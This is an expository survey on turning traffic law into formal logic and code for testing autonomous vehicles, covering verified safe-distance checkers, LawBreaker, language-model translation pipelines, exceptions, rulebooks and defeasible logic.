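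According to the proof, the resulting checker returns "true" exactly when no collision would occur under these assumptions. Isabelle also generates code from the definitions, and Rizaldi and colleagues ran this code on 3.9 million data points from a US highway. The checker found the distance safe in 99.74% of them. When they replaced the measurements with ranges to allow for error, the share the checker could confirm as safe fell to 91% with the widest ranges. Rizaldi and Immler (2020) published the proof, *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, in a public archive under an open licence, so others can rerun it.

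A proof of this kind guarantees only that the checker matches the definition, which may still differ from the law. To illustrate this, the table shows the gap that each of three versions of the safe-distance rule requires when both vehicles are travelling at 108 km/h.

| Version | Reaction time | Maximum braking, ego vehicle and vehicle in front | Required gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rizaldi and colleagues, 2016 | 0 s | 7.84 and 7.84 m/s² | Anything above 0 m |
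| Maierhofer and colleagues, 2020 | 0.3 s | 10 and 10.5 m/s² | About 11 m |
| Rizaldi and colleagues, 2017 | 1 s | 8 and 8 m/s² | More than 30 m |

The 2016 version assumes that an autonomous vehicle reacts almost instantly, so at equal speeds it accepts a car driving centimetres behind another. The 2017 version adds a reaction time. Esterle and colleagues, who also assumed a reaction time of one second, found many more violations than the 2016 work did and attributed the difference to the reaction time. Both versions have correct Isabelle proofs, but these don't establish which version a court would accept.

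Overtaking is a clearer case of a correct proof about a questionable definition. The detector in the 2017 paper divides overtaking into four moments: the car touches the lane divider, enters the next lane completely, touches the divider again, and is back in its original lane. If the car moves out but never returns, the detector discards the first two moments and reports no overtaking. The detector verified in Isabelle therefore uses a narrow definition of overtaking that requires the car to return, although German courts use a broader one.

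The same paper contains a formula that was too strict, and whose repair was too loose. The StVO requires a driver who has overtaken to return to the right lane "as soon as possible", which Rizaldi and colleagues wrote as

G(merging ↔ safe_to_return)

The double arrow means "exactly when". The predicate merging is true only at the moment when the car starts to move back, so the formula requires returning to be safe at that moment and unsafe at every other. But a car that has just overtaken normally pulls further ahead, so returning stays safe. An ordinary overtaking manoeuvre they simulated satisfied the other rules and failed this one. It passed after they weakened the formula to G(merging → safe_to_return), which forbids returning too early. But a car that stays in the left lane for the next hour also satisfies the weaker formula, so it no longer enforces "as soon as possible". They note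 that a logic with time limits could restore this requirement. Someone would then have to decide how many seconds "as soon as possible" allows.

Some gaps are technical, and an engineer can test or tighten all of them. Users have to trust the code generator, and in the 2017 example the generated program used rounded numbers where the proof used exact real numbers. The model also assumes that each vehicle brakes at a constant rate. The liability argument depends on whether the definition captures the law, which is a matter of legal judgment.

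### Article 38 in LawBreaker

Sun and colleagues designed their LawBreaker language to apply broadly. It describes the road from the driver's position, with variables such as "the traffic light ahead", so a formula works on any map that supplies those variables. In AVUnit, the scenario language they built on, a tester has to name each light by its identifier and rewrite the rule for every map. They translated the traffic laws of both China and Singapore into LawBreaker.

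Their formula for Article 38, on traffic lights, has five parts. Each applies in one situation and requires a certain speed within a few time steps.

| Situation | Article 38 | The formula |
|---|---|---|
| Green, within 2 units of the stop line or junction, nobody with priority ahead | Vehicles may pass; turning vehicles must not hinder pedestrians or traffic going straight | Faster than 0.5 km/h within 2 time steps |
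| Yellow, at the stop line | Vehicles that have crossed the line may continue | Faster than 0.5 km/h within 2 time steps |
| Yellow, up to 3.5 units before the line | No explicit instruction | Slower than 0.5 km/h within 3 time steps |
| Red, within 2 units of the line or junction, not turning right | Vehicles must not pass | Slower than 0.5 km/h within 3 time steps |
| Red, within 2 units, turning right, nobody with priority ahead | Vehicles may pass if they don't hinder others | Faster than 0.5 km/h within 2 time steps |

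None of the numbers in the table come from the article.

The formula turns the permissions on yellow and red into duties, as it does on green. A driver may legally wait at a red light instead of turning right, but a car that waits breaks the formula. Sun and colleagues have a reason to want cars to move. In one of their tests, a car that had already reached the line when the light turned yellow hesitated and then crossed on red, which is dangerous. That crossing also breaks the part of the formula on red lights, though, so a tester could catch it without a duty to move on yellow.

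The duty also depends on how the software decides that someone with priority is ahead. For pedestrians, it marks out an area in front of the car, checks whether anyone is in it, and uses the distance to the crossing to estimate whether that person is likely to cross. A pedestrian on a crossing counts as ahead only within five metres. If she is six metres away and the light is green, the formula requires the car to move, so a car that waits for her violates it.

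When the light is red, the formula restricts the car's speed but not its position, so a car that brakes late and stops a metre beyond the line can satisfy it. Maierhofer and colleagues instead forbid the car to pass the stop line or be in the junction while the light is red, which is closer to the words "must not pass".

They also treat yellow differently. Their traffic-light rule, which they support with passages from a commentary and four court decisions, forbids the ego vehicle to cross on yellow if it can stop before the junction without braking harder than 4 m/s². At that limit, the stopping distance is about 24 metres at 50 km/h and 9 metres at 30 km/h, whereas LawBreaker's threshold is 3.5 units at any speed. If the units are metres, a car travelling at 50 km/h three metres from the line when the light changes would have to brake at about 32 m/s² to stop in time.

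Even so, the German formula has a loophole. It forbids crossing on yellow only if stopping has remained possible ever since the light changed. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h is 60 metres from the line when the light turns yellow. It has plenty of room to stop, but if it keeps going, it can no longer stop within the braking limit once it is less than 24 metres away. The condition is then false, and the formula lets the car cross. To close the loophole, the formula would have to test whether the car had room to stop when the light changed.

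### Using the formulas to find violations

LawBreaker also generates tests from its formulas. It first splits each formula into the different ways of breaking it. For example, G((a ∨ b) → c) requires c whenever a or b is true, so there are two ways to break it: F(a ∧ ¬c) and F(b ∧ ¬c). A car can break the yellow light rule by staying put when it is already at the line, or by driving on when it should have stopped. Without the split, a search could keep finding the easier violation and never reach the other. The 24 rules that Sun and colleagues could test gave 82 ways to break them.

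The search is a genetic algorithm, a method that repeatedly selects, combines and varies the best candidates. The program starts with 20 random scenarios and runs each in the simulator. For every kind of violation not yet found, it uses robustness to measure how close each run came to that violation, and keeps the closest scenario. It produces the next 20 scenarios by combining the ones it kept and changing details such as the weather, the time of day, or a pedestrian's position. When one of these violations occurs in a run, the program saves the scenario and stops searching for that violation. After 20 more generations, it has run 420 tests.

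Sun and colleagues compared LawBreaker's guided search with 420 random tests, using three road layouts, two versions of Baidu's Apollo and four runs of each combination. Depending on the layout and version, the guided search found an average of 16 to 25 of the 82 kinds of violation, and random testing found 15 to 24. The guided search was ahead in all six comparisons, but always by fewer than five violations. Random tests checked against the same formulas did nearly as well, which suggests that much of LawBreaker's value comes from using the traffic law as an oracle rather than from the search.

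Sun and colleagues count each numbered clause as a separate rule. Apollo violated 14 of the 24 rules, and those 14 come from eight articles and include all three clauses of Article 38. Apollo 5.0 violated 12 of them, and the newer Apollo 6.0 violated all 14. They attribute the difference to a deep-learning model in Apollo 6.0, which drove more aggressively.

At least one of the 14, the green-light clause, is doubtful because a car can break its formula only by failing to move. The red and yellow clauses include duties to move too, but Sun and colleagues also describe one car that rushed through a yellow light and caused an accident, and another that crossed on red.

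They also report 173 tests in which Apollo broke a law and had an accident, 77 with Apollo 5.0 and 96 with Apollo 6.0. They describe the violations as causing the accidents, but their table marks a rule whenever a violation and an accident occurred in the same run, even if the two were unrelated. For example, a crashed car standing at a green light also breaks the green-light formula. The 173 cases are therefore good evidence that the search finds dangerous situations, but weaker evidence about which rule Apollo should have followed to avoid them.

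### What manual work costs and why people keep doing it

The largest German project, described in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023), formalised 111 StVO rules for motorway driving alone. It needed a vehicle manufacturer, a law firm and a software company. The partners first clarified the legal meaning of the terms, then built a vocabulary of basic concepts such as "vehicle" and "in front of", and then wrote the formal rules. They implemented a subset by hand and ran it on simulated traffic.

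Other teams have kept the work manageable by narrowing its scope. Manas and colleagues call encoding an entire traffic code arduous and note that researchers often start with a subset, such as motorway driving or basic intersections. Maierhofer and colleagues excluded pedestrians, cyclists, buses and police signals from their intersection rules, and Esterle and colleagues postponed right of way and the duty to keep right. Much of the legal work must also be redone for each country, although predicates such as "in the same lane" can be reused.

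Automating the translation would save much of this labour, but someone would still have to choose between a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and one of 1 second, which is as much a legal decision as a technical one. Manas and colleagues stress that legal experts should validate the rules and that thresholds must be legally defensible. Scoring automatic translations also requires expert-written formulas as references, even though experts can disagree.

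Expert formulas contain mistakes, as the yellow-light loophole and the "as soon as possible" rule show. The four-stage method adds a record of each formula's plain-language rule and legal sources, so a lawyer who disagrees with a verdict can trace it to the sentence or number that produced it.

The 111-rule project also avoided choosing a single number for a vague term by writing every rule twice, once to detect certain compliance and once to detect certain violation. For the safe distance at 108 km/h, an engineer might treat any gap over 30 metres as lawful and any gap under 11 metres as a violation. A car following at 20 metres would get neither verdict, and a person would have to look at the case.

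## How language models translate rules into logic and code

A language model can draft a formula for a traffic rule in seconds. Without guidance, though, it may use notation and predicates that don't fit the software that has to run the formula. Researchers therefore build a pipeline around the model. A program sends it a prompt containing the rule, a list of predicates, and some worked examples or instructions. The model returns a formula, and a parser checks whether it follows the grammar of the formal language.

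### What each part of the pipeline prevents

Suppose the rule is "signal for at least three seconds before changing lane". One correct translation is G(starts_lane_change → H[0,3] signal_on), which requires the signal to have been on for the whole three seconds before each lane change. The table shows what each part of the pipeline contributes.

| Part | In this example | What can go wrong without it |
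|---|---|---|
| Rule text | The sentence about signalling | The model relies on what it remembers of traffic law, perhaps another country's |
| List of predicates | starts_lane_change, signal_on, each with a short description | The model invents a name such as indicator_active, which no software computes |
| Worked examples | Another rule next to its formula | The model writes □ where the software expects G, or counts time steps instead of seconds |
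| Instructions | "Separate the condition from the duty before writing the formula" | The model goes straight to a formula and drops a condition |
| Parser | A check of brackets, operators and intervals | A missing bracket stops the test software |

If the parser rejects a formula, the program can return the error message to the model and ask for another attempt. NeuroSTAR, the system by Saha and colleagues that translates English into LTLf, does this up to a fixed number of times, and also sends back any formula that contains a predicate missing from the list. Zin and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a list of 60 predicates but let it add new ones where none fitted. They left the question of how to review those additions to later work.

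A formula can pass all these checks and still be wrong. If the model writes F[0,3] instead of H[0,3], the formula is grammatical and uses only listed predicates, but a car that starts signalling two seconds after it begins to change lanes would still satisfy it.

The list of predicates also limits which rules the model can translate. If it has no entry for hindering a pedestrian, the model has to leave that condition out or misuse another predicate. Zin's team took its 60 predicates from existing hand-written Prolog versions of traffic rules. Saha and colleagues had no such list for Virginia's driving code, so they had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the code and write one. Each of the resulting 352 predicates still needs grounding before it can run on a trace.

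Zhang and Rausch (2025) also have the model do part of the grounding. Their pipeline generates a logical formula together with the executable code for its predicates. They use it to find errors in driving maps, but the approach would also apply to checking driving. The drawback for test oracles is that a model that misreads a rule can build the same misreading into both the formula and the predicates, so neither reveals the error in the other.

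### TR2MTL: two examples and a vote

In 2024, Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke published TR2MTL, an early pipeline of this kind for traffic rules. It translates rules into metric temporal logic, and they intended an engineer to check its output. For their experiment, they assembled 50 pairs, each with a rule from German law or the Vienna Convention and its formula.

Each prompt contained two worked examples. In the main version, the examples also showed the reasoning that leads from the rule to the formula (chain-of-thought prompting). The researchers ran each prompt five times, took the majority answer and marked it by hand. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, got 72.91% of the formulas right when the examples included reasoning and 43.75% when they didn't. These percentages match 35 and 21 correct answers out of 48, the number of pairs left if the two worked examples came from the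 same 50.

Taking the majority answer from several runs protects against occasional errors but not against a consistent misreading. Suppose the model translates a rule correctly in 80% of runs, and its wrong answers are all alike. The majority of five runs is then right about 94% of the time. If the model gets a rule right in only 40% of runs, the majority is right about 32% of the time, which is worse than a single run. Five matching answers therefore show only that the model is consistent, and an engineer who treats them as confirmation may skip the rules that most need checking.

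GPT-4's result is now mainly of historical interest, but the gap between the two prompts influenced later work. If a model translates better when it writes out intermediate steps, researchers then need to work out which steps it should write.

### Four stages for one overtaking rule

Zin and colleagues based their steps on how a person might read a rule. They translate rules into Prolog, and their 20 test rules come from German court decisions on Sign 295, the solid white line. One of these rules forbids drivers to use the oncoming lane when overtaking on a road with a solid white line. *Translating German traffic cases into logical rules* (Satoh, 2025) describes related work by the same group on extracting such rules from court cases.

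The model first sorts the sentence into roles. The agent is the driver, the main action is overtaking, and the method is using the oncoming lane. The condition is the solid white line, and the rule is a prohibition with no exception. The method is separate from the main action because the rule bans only one way of overtaking. Another of the 20 rules expressly allows drivers to overtake if they don't touch the line and keep a sufficient distance from others, so a translation that banned all overtaking would contradict it.

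At this stage the model also lists facts that are implicit in the rule, for example that the line separates opposing traffic and that overtaking normally involves changing lanes.

In the next stage, called scene completion, the model describes the situation in ordinary prose: a driver is behind a slower vehicle on a road with a solid center line and would have to cross into the oncoming lane to pass. A reviewer who can't read Prolog can check this description for mistakes, such as the wrong kind of road.

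In the third stage, the model turns the roles and the scene into a Prolog rule. Slightly shortened and with simpler variable names, its answer is:

```
prohibited(overtake(Driver, Car)) :-
    driving_on(Driver, Own),
    driving_on(Car, Own),
    oncoming_lane(Other, Own),
    separated_by_line(Own, Line, Other),
    solid_white(Line),
    do_by(overtake(Driver, Car), use_lane(Driver, Other)).
```

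The first two conditions place both vehicles in the same lane. The next three give the facts about the road, most of which the original sentence doesn't state. The last condition limits the ban to overtaking through the oncoming lane, so it doesn't apply to a driver who can pass without leaving the lane.

The fourth stage puts everything into a fixed format: the original rule, the roles, the scene, the code and a short explanation of how they fit together. Reviewers can use this to trace errors, but the explanation comes from the same model as the code and can repeat its mistakes.

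All four stages run in a single prompt without worked examples. For comparison, Zin and colleagues had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, translate the rules directly, once from plain English and once from a controlled form of English, with 19 worked examples in each prompt. Human experts judged every translation and counted it as correct if the code ran and was faithful to the rule.

| Input and prompt | Worked examples | Correct, out of 20 |
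|---|---|---|
| Plain English, four stages | 0 | 15 |
| Plain English, direct | 19 | 12 |
| Controlled English, direct | 19 | 11 |

The four-stage prompt correctly translated four rules that direct translation from plain English got wrong, but mistranslated one that direct translation got right. All three methods failed on the same three rules. Two of these neither require nor forbid any action by a driver, which makes them hard to fit into a program whose rules start with "prohibited", "obligatory" or "permitted". One states that crossing the line does not in itself break the ban on overtaking, and the other that a pedestrian crossing the road may trust that no vehicle is coming from the left in the oncoming lane.

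Zin and colleagues credit the improvement to their four stages, but the comparison can't distinguish the effect of those stages from the effect of reasoning in general. The direct prompts included an instruction not to provide explanations, so the model had to produce code at once. Asking it to think the rule through first might have produced some of the same improvement, as the TR2MTL result suggests. The 15 correct rules also can't be compared with TR2MTL's 72.91%, because the rules, target languages and models all differ.

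### When background knowledge goes too far

In scene completion, the model adds details that the law leaves out, and it can add false ones. For the overtaking rule, GPT-4.1 listed as a fact that roads with a solid white line have at least one lane in each direction. This is false where the line marks the edge of the carriageway, as it does in several of the other 19 rules. The mistake does no harm in the overtaking rule, because the code checks for an oncoming lane anyway, but it could in a rule that relied on the assumption without checking it.

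In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency on Chinese traffic law. Their system writes driving requirements in words instead of formulas, but before it can do so it has to work out which situations each legal provision covers. They labelled 310 provisions with tags from a catalogue of 227 road features and situations, then asked Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese language model, to tag the same provisions. When prompted directly, the model found about 96% of the tags that applied, but only about 19% of the tags it assigned were right.

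For instance, a provision that only mentioned traffic lights often also received the tags for intersections and crosswalks. Jian and colleagues think the model goes by what usually occurs together on real roads rather than by the conditions in the text. Letting it reason before answering raised the share of correct tags to only 23%. Training it on labelled provisions, with a short learned prompt for each tag, raised the share to 76%, and it still found 95% of the tags that applied. A larger model might need less help.

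The same tendency could make a test oracle miss violations. If a model adds "at a junction" to a rule about red lights, the formula doesn't apply to a light on an open stretch of road, so a car that runs that light passes the test.

### Why controlled English did not help

A controlled language restricts grammar and vocabulary so that each sentence has one meaning. In the experiment by Zin and colleagues, the model translated one fewer rule correctly from controlled English than from the original text, even though restating a rule in controlled English resembles the plain-language stage of the expert method.

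With controlled English, the model correctly translated three rules that it had got wrong from plain English, but it mistranslated four others that it had got right, so the totals are close. One of the three concerns a lane "for traffic travelling straight ahead or turning left", where the model working from plain English had turned "or" into "and". Zin and colleagues explain that the controlled version often lacked contextual inference. It tidies up the sentence but doesn't add the lanes, directions of travel and other facts that the law assumes, which the four-stage prompt makes the model supply.

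The experiment's controlled English also followed the grammar of Logical English only loosely. Real Logical English has a compiler, a program that converts it into Prolog by fixed rules. The language model had to convert the imitation itself, so the experiment lost the main technical advantage of a controlled language.

Dal Pont, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *You Take the High Road, and I'll Take the Low Road*, used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to translate the UK Highway Code into Logical English. The Logical English compiler then converts the translation into Prolog. Logical English uses templates, which are sentence patterns with slots, such as "*an agent* must *an action* at *a location*". Every sentence has to match a template word for word outside the slots.

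An early prompt gave the model only a general description of the language, and its output varied between trials. A second prompt added explicit steps and one worked example, Rule 171 on stop signs. With this prompt, the model splits the text into sentences, identifies the subject, the action, the kind of duty and the conditions, assigns a template to each part and assembles the rule. If the compiler reports an error, the model receives the error message, the original text and its previous attempt, and generates the rule again.

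Such an error can be as small as one word. In one of the paper's examples, the model wrote that the ego vehicle must give way to traffic "on" the main road, but its template contained the word "at". After the compiler reported the error, the model created a new template with an extra slot and changed "on" to "at". According to the abstract, error correction improves the accuracy of the rules.

The human evaluation is less encouraging. Three reviewers assessed translations of four rules, deciding each question by majority. They judged three translations faithful to the Highway Code but only one correct as Logical English. Two of the four had errors, and in the reviewers' view the model identified one and fixed neither. Dal Pont and colleagues call the findings preliminary, and four rules are too few to estimate a success rate. Still, the model seems to have interpreted most of these rules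 correctly but to have had trouble writing in an unfamiliar notation, which is a problem that controlled English creates.

Controlled English may help reviewers more than it helps the model. A lawyer can read "ego can move off if safe gap exists in traffic" without training, and the compiler guarantees that the Prolog has the same structure as the sentence the lawyer approved. As with any other formula, though, the lawyer can't see the predicates behind "safe gap".

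### Forcing the model to write correct grammar

Instead of repairing errors afterwards, a program can stop the model from making errors of grammar at all. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. In grammar-constrained generation, the program keeps track of what the model has written so far, works out which tokens the grammar allows next, and sets the scores of all others to minus infinity. The probability of a token v then becomes

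p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_u), with the sum taken over the allowed tokens u,

where z_v is the token's score. Every forbidden token gets a probability of zero.

Suppose the model has written "G(" and gives a closing bracket a probability of 0.5, the predicate "stopped" 0.3 and the predicate "green" 0.2. Because the grammar doesn't allow empty brackets, the closing bracket's probability drops to zero and the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4, so the formula stays well formed whichever predicate the model picks.

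*Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) describes GraFT, a system built on this principle. It uses T5, an older and much smaller model than GPT-4, with a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. The grammar allows between 1 and 20 of these tokens at each step. The researchers apply the same restriction during training, so the model doesn't have to learn to avoid tokens that could never be right.

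Before the translation, a second small model, BERT, marks which words belong to which predicate. In the instruction to follow an asset "if it leaves there", it has to link "it" to the asset and "there" to a street named earlier. English and colleagues use BERT because it labels the words of a sentence without rewriting them. When they had GPT-4o replace the predicates with placeholders, it also smoothed the wording and dropped "eventually", which changes the formula. GPT-4 also became less accurate as sentences grew. With 11 to 15 predicates, which a long section of a traffic code can easily contain, its accuracy fell to between 70% and 72%, while BERT's stayed above 95%.

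With 2,000 training examples, GraFT translated more than 99% of the test sentences correctly on each of three benchmarks. All three consist of robot commands and are repetitive. One of them, CW, has 2,130 different sentences but only 39 different formulas, so a model can do well by learning to recognise 39 patterns. When English and colleagues tested GraFT on each benchmark after leaving it out of the training data, accuracy fell to 63%, 41% and 21%. This was still better than the rival system they tested, and the formulas were grammatical even on the benchmark with 21% accuracy. Traffic rules would be just as new to the model, so its accuracy on them could also be low.

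Constraining the grammar can also hide evidence that the model is failing. In the example above, the model ranked a closing bracket highest, which suggests that it was no longer producing a coherent formula. Without the constraint, a parser would have rejected the result and prompted another attempt. The constrained model writes "stopped" instead and continues, so users don't see that it was about to fail.

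### Writing the check as a program

A test oracle doesn't have to be a formula. Language models have seen far more ordinary program code than temporal logic, so it may be easier for them to write the check directly as a program. For the signalling rule, it might look like this:

```
for t in lane_change_starts(trace):
    if not signal_on_throughout(trace, t - 3, t):
        report("no signal before lane change", t)
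```

In *Facilitating Logical Flaw Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems Through LLM-Empowered Oracle Generation*, Huang, Dai and colleagues present LawSentry, a system in which a language model first formalises a traffic law and then converts the result into code using a library of reusable functions. In the example above, lane_change_starts and signal_on_throughout would be such functions. The library serves the same purpose as the predicate list, but its functions are already executable, so the grounding is done once and every new rule can use it.

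Code can also express things that a temporal formula cannot, such as a loop over all the other vehicles. But it is harder for a lawyer to read, and there is no general method for deciding whether two programs accept the same traces. Software can decide this automatically for two LTLf formulas.

Huang and colleagues generated 55 oracles for traffic laws from four countries and regions. The oracles run on two widely used simulators, LGSVL and Carla, and detected violations with an accuracy of 95.5%. The researchers compared their method with a plain prompt and an existing learning-based tool, and report gains of 44.0% in the share of oracles that run and of 54.0% to 61.6% in detection accuracy. They saw improvements with models from the GPT, DeepSeek and Llama families. Using the oracles, they found seven previously unknown flaws in each of Baidu's Apollo 7.0 and 8.0.

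The 95.5% measures how often an oracle gave the right verdict on a run, whereas the figures for TR2MTL and the four-stage prompt measure how many translations a person judged correct. An oracle with a mistaken condition can still give the right verdict on any run where that condition makes no difference. Verdict accuracy is arguably the more useful measure for finding faults in a driving system, provided the runs include the awkward cases.

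### What newer models change

As of December 2026, there appear to be no published results on translating traffic law with current frontier models such as GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4. The most recent models in a study of driving law are those Saha and colleagues used in NeuroSTAR, chiefly Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5. As a baseline, they also gave these two models an ordinary prompt with a predicate list and five worked examples. Without special training, the models averaged 93.4% and 97.4% on two benchmarks from which the researchers had removed ambiguous sentences.

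Those benchmarks contain short instructions for robots and sentences built from eight fixed patterns. The robot instructions average nine words, while sections of Virginia's driving code average 273, so the scores can't be carried over to traffic law. The scores do suggest that recent models need little help with temporal logic notation, and that techniques such as grammar-constrained generation help them less than they help T5.

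The four-stage prompt may also have lost some of its advantage, because many recent models reason through a problem before they answer, even without being told to. Rerunning the 20 German rules on such a model, with and without the four stages, would show whether the stages still help.

Even with a stronger model, the prompt still has to list the predicates that a particular team's software computes, because the model can't infer them. A stronger model also can't determine what a vague legal term means. Zin and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 tended to translate expressions such as "reasonable distance" into a predicate like safe_distance(Vehicle, FrontVehicle) and leave it undefined, so someone still has to supply the numerical threshold. A newer model might supply one unasked, and a reviewer would then have to notice that it came from the model.

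## Exceptions, cross-references and deciding which rule applies

Suppose a car is waiting at a red light when an ambulance comes up behind it with its siren on. One rule requires the car to stay behind the stop line, but another lets it cross to make way. Manas and Paschke, in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, take the first rule from § 37 of the German StVO and the second from § 35 and the Vienna Convention. An expert or a language model that translates § 37 alone can follow its wording exactly and still produce a test that fails a car for crossing the line to let the ambulance through.

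Many traffic rules depend on other rules. Some of these links are explicit, as when one section applies "except as provided in" another, while others become apparent only when two rules apply to the same situation. Exceptions may also be vague. *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance* (2012) cites a French rule that keeps vehicles on the roadway "except in case of absolute emergency". It also describes a car stuck in a lane between a continuous line and a sidewalk, where the law forbids overtaking. A human driver might wait a while, check for oncoming traffic and cross the line, but an autonomous car that follows each rule separately would stay where it is.

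### Writing the exception into the formula

An engineer can add the exception to the formula itself. Manas and Paschke start with a red-light rule in MTL, roughly G(at_red_light → before_line ∧ stopped), and extend it with an "or":

G(at_red_light → (before_line ∧ stopped) ∨ (priority_vehicle_behind ∧ crosses_line))

A car that crosses the line on red now passes if a priority vehicle is behind it. Any MTL checker can evaluate the formula, and the result is still pass or fail.

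To test it, Manas and Paschke edited existing driving scenarios, because public datasets rarely contain such cases. In one version, the car crosses the line and lets the emergency vehicle through. In the other, it stays where it is and the two collide. They class the second version as a violation, but their published formula accepts it up to the collision, because a car that has stopped before the line satisfies the first half of the "or". The formula allows the car to make way but doesn't require it to. That duty needs a separate formula, such as G(priority_vehicle_behind → F[0,5] makes_way), and someone has to choose the time limit, which is five seconds in this example.

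The exception also applies only while the ambulance is behind the car. A car that crossed the line on red to make way can therefore fail if it is still standing there after the ambulance has overtaken it. Writing O[0,20] priority_vehicle_behind would extend the exception by 20 seconds. Manas and Paschke also left out the check for a siren or blue light to keep the example short, so the formula as printed lets a car run a red light even when the ambulance behind it is just returning to its garage.

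An engineer can repair each of these faults, but maintaining the formulas is harder. Making way for an ambulance may also justify crossing a solid line or entering a bus lane, so the engineer has to add the same condition to several formulas. Each exception also needs limits, since the car must not hit a pedestrian while making way. Each addition changes a formula that a lawyer may already have approved.

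### Ranking the rules

A rulebook ranks rules without changing them. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed the idea for nuTonomy's self-driving cars in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule assigns every possible run a violation score, which is zero if the run fully complies. Run x is at least as good as run y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that y violates more than x does.

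In the ambulance example, the highest-ranked rule might be to avoid collisions, the second to avoid delaying an emergency vehicle, and the third to stay behind the stop line at a red light. The table gives illustrative scores for three runs.

| Run | Collision | Delay to the ambulance | Distance past the line on red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays put | 0 | 20 s | 0 m |
| Edges forward and aside | 0 | 0 s | 2 m |
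| Drives across the junction | 0 | 0 s | 25 m |

Edging forward is best. Staying put causes more delay. Driving across causes the same delay as edging forward but takes the car further than necessary, which counts against it because the red-light rule still counts. The formula with the "or" accepts all three runs while the ambulance is behind the car.

The order can leave some rules unranked relative to each other. Censi and colleagues give the example of a car that can pass an obstacle by staying in its lane with little clearance or by crossing the lane boundary. If neither lane-keeping nor clearance ranks higher, the rulebook doesn't rank one option above the other. The developer is then free to decide, but a test oracle has no verdict to return. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) avoids such gaps by grouping rules into classes and ranking the classes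 in a single order.

Even a complete order only compares runs, while a test must return a pass or a fail. If edging forward one metre would have been enough, a car that moved two metres did not choose the best option. The tester has to work out what else the car could have done, or set a threshold for passing.

*ScenicRules*, which combines 19 ranked rules with driving scenarios, counts a run as a counterexample if it breaks any rule. By that standard, a simple rule-based planner failed in 76.6% of runs in ordinary traffic without pedestrians. The benchmark therefore also calculates an error value, in which each broken rule has a weight of 2^m, where m is the number of rules ranked below it, so one broken rule always outweighs all lower-ranked rules together. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same planner averaged 0.127, which suggests that most of its failures involved low-ranked rules. The error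 value does not depend on the size of a violation, so crossing the line by 2 metres adds as much to it as crossing by 25 metres.

How to rank the rules is often a legal or ethical choice. Censi and colleagues fed a planner false data showing that two vehicles had appeared 12 metres ahead, too close for the car to stop. When all collisions ranked equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake before hitting a vehicle. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault took priority, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way. They argue that national or global regulations, not engineers, should set such priorities after public debate.

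ScenicRules checks its priority order for rules against people's preferences between pairs of trajectories in 92 situations. Its 19 rules have more than 10^35 possible orders, so it sorts them into groups and ranks the groups. The resulting rulebook matched about 81% of the preferences, close to the 84% rate at which a typical annotator agreed with the group. In one situation where pedestrians came close to the car, the rulebook ranked swerving to keep a distance higher, but most people wanted the car to hold its course. Choosing a separate order for each situation raised agreement to 86%, although those orders were fitted to the same preferences used to score them. These scores measure agreement with what people prefer, which may differ from what the law requires.

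Rulebooks make it easy to reuse work across countries. Censi and colleagues start with a base rulebook and add local rules and priorities. They prove that adding a rule below all the others preserves the existing strict preferences. This guarantee doesn't cover a local rule near the top, so adding one means checking the old priorities again. Scale is also a difficulty, since nuTonomy's production rulebooks had about 15 rules and the researchers estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200.

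### Letting one rule defeat another

Defeasible logic is closer to how lawyers handle exceptions. A defeasible rule supports a conclusion unless a stronger rule defeats it. The *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* include work that combines this logic with obligations, prohibitions and permissions to encode traffic rules. Bhuiyan applied the combination to overtaking in Queensland, Australia, as *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) notes. The ambulance example might look like this, where "=>" means "normally implies":

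```
r1: red_light                    => forbidden   cross_line
r2: ambulance_behind             => obligatory  make_way
r3: red_light, ambulance_behind  => permitted   cross_line
r4: pedestrian_on_crossing       => forbidden   cross_line
r3 > r1,  r4 > r3
```

The last line is the superiority relation, which states which rule prevails when two conflict. If the light is red and nothing else is happening, r1 forbids crossing. When an ambulance arrives, r3 defeats r1, and crossing becomes lawful. If a pedestrian then steps onto the crossing, r4 defeats r3, and the ban returns. The duty to make way is a separate rule, r2, so a car that ignores the ambulance violates it even though the car is allowed to stay behind the line.

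The logic has two other kinds of rule, strict rules and defeaters. Strict rules have no exceptions and suit definitions, such as "an ambulance is a vehicle". A defeater blocks a conclusion without proving the opposite. For example, a broken traffic light could block the ban in r1 without permitting anyone to drive on.

With this encoding, r1 can stay close to the statute's wording, and an engineer can add an exception without rewriting r1. A lawyer can see which rule prevailed and why. Under existing legal principles, a specific rule usually prevails over a general one, and a later law over an earlier one. These principles can conflict with each other, so for some pairs of rules a person has to decide which one prevails.

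If nobody has ranked r1 and r3, the logic derives neither that crossing is forbidden nor that it is permitted. That is safer than guessing, but it leaves the test without a verdict. Manas and colleagues list rare situations in which several obscure rules interact as an open problem. Basic defeasible logic also does not represent time or severity. It cannot express by itself how long the permission lasts after the ambulance has passed, and it does not distinguish crossing the line by 2 metres from crossing it by 25. An engineer could use it to decide which rules apply at each moment and use temporal logic for deadlines and distances.

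### Matching laws to a scenario

All three encodings assume that someone has already found the relevant rules. In April 2026, Jian and colleagues published a pipeline that automates this search for Chinese traffic law and then derives what a vehicle must and must not do. Its 227 tags form a tree whose six main branches cover the road, infrastructure, traffic management, the environment, road users and other objects, and digital information. Each tag is a path through the tree, such as /Road/Intersection/T-intersection.

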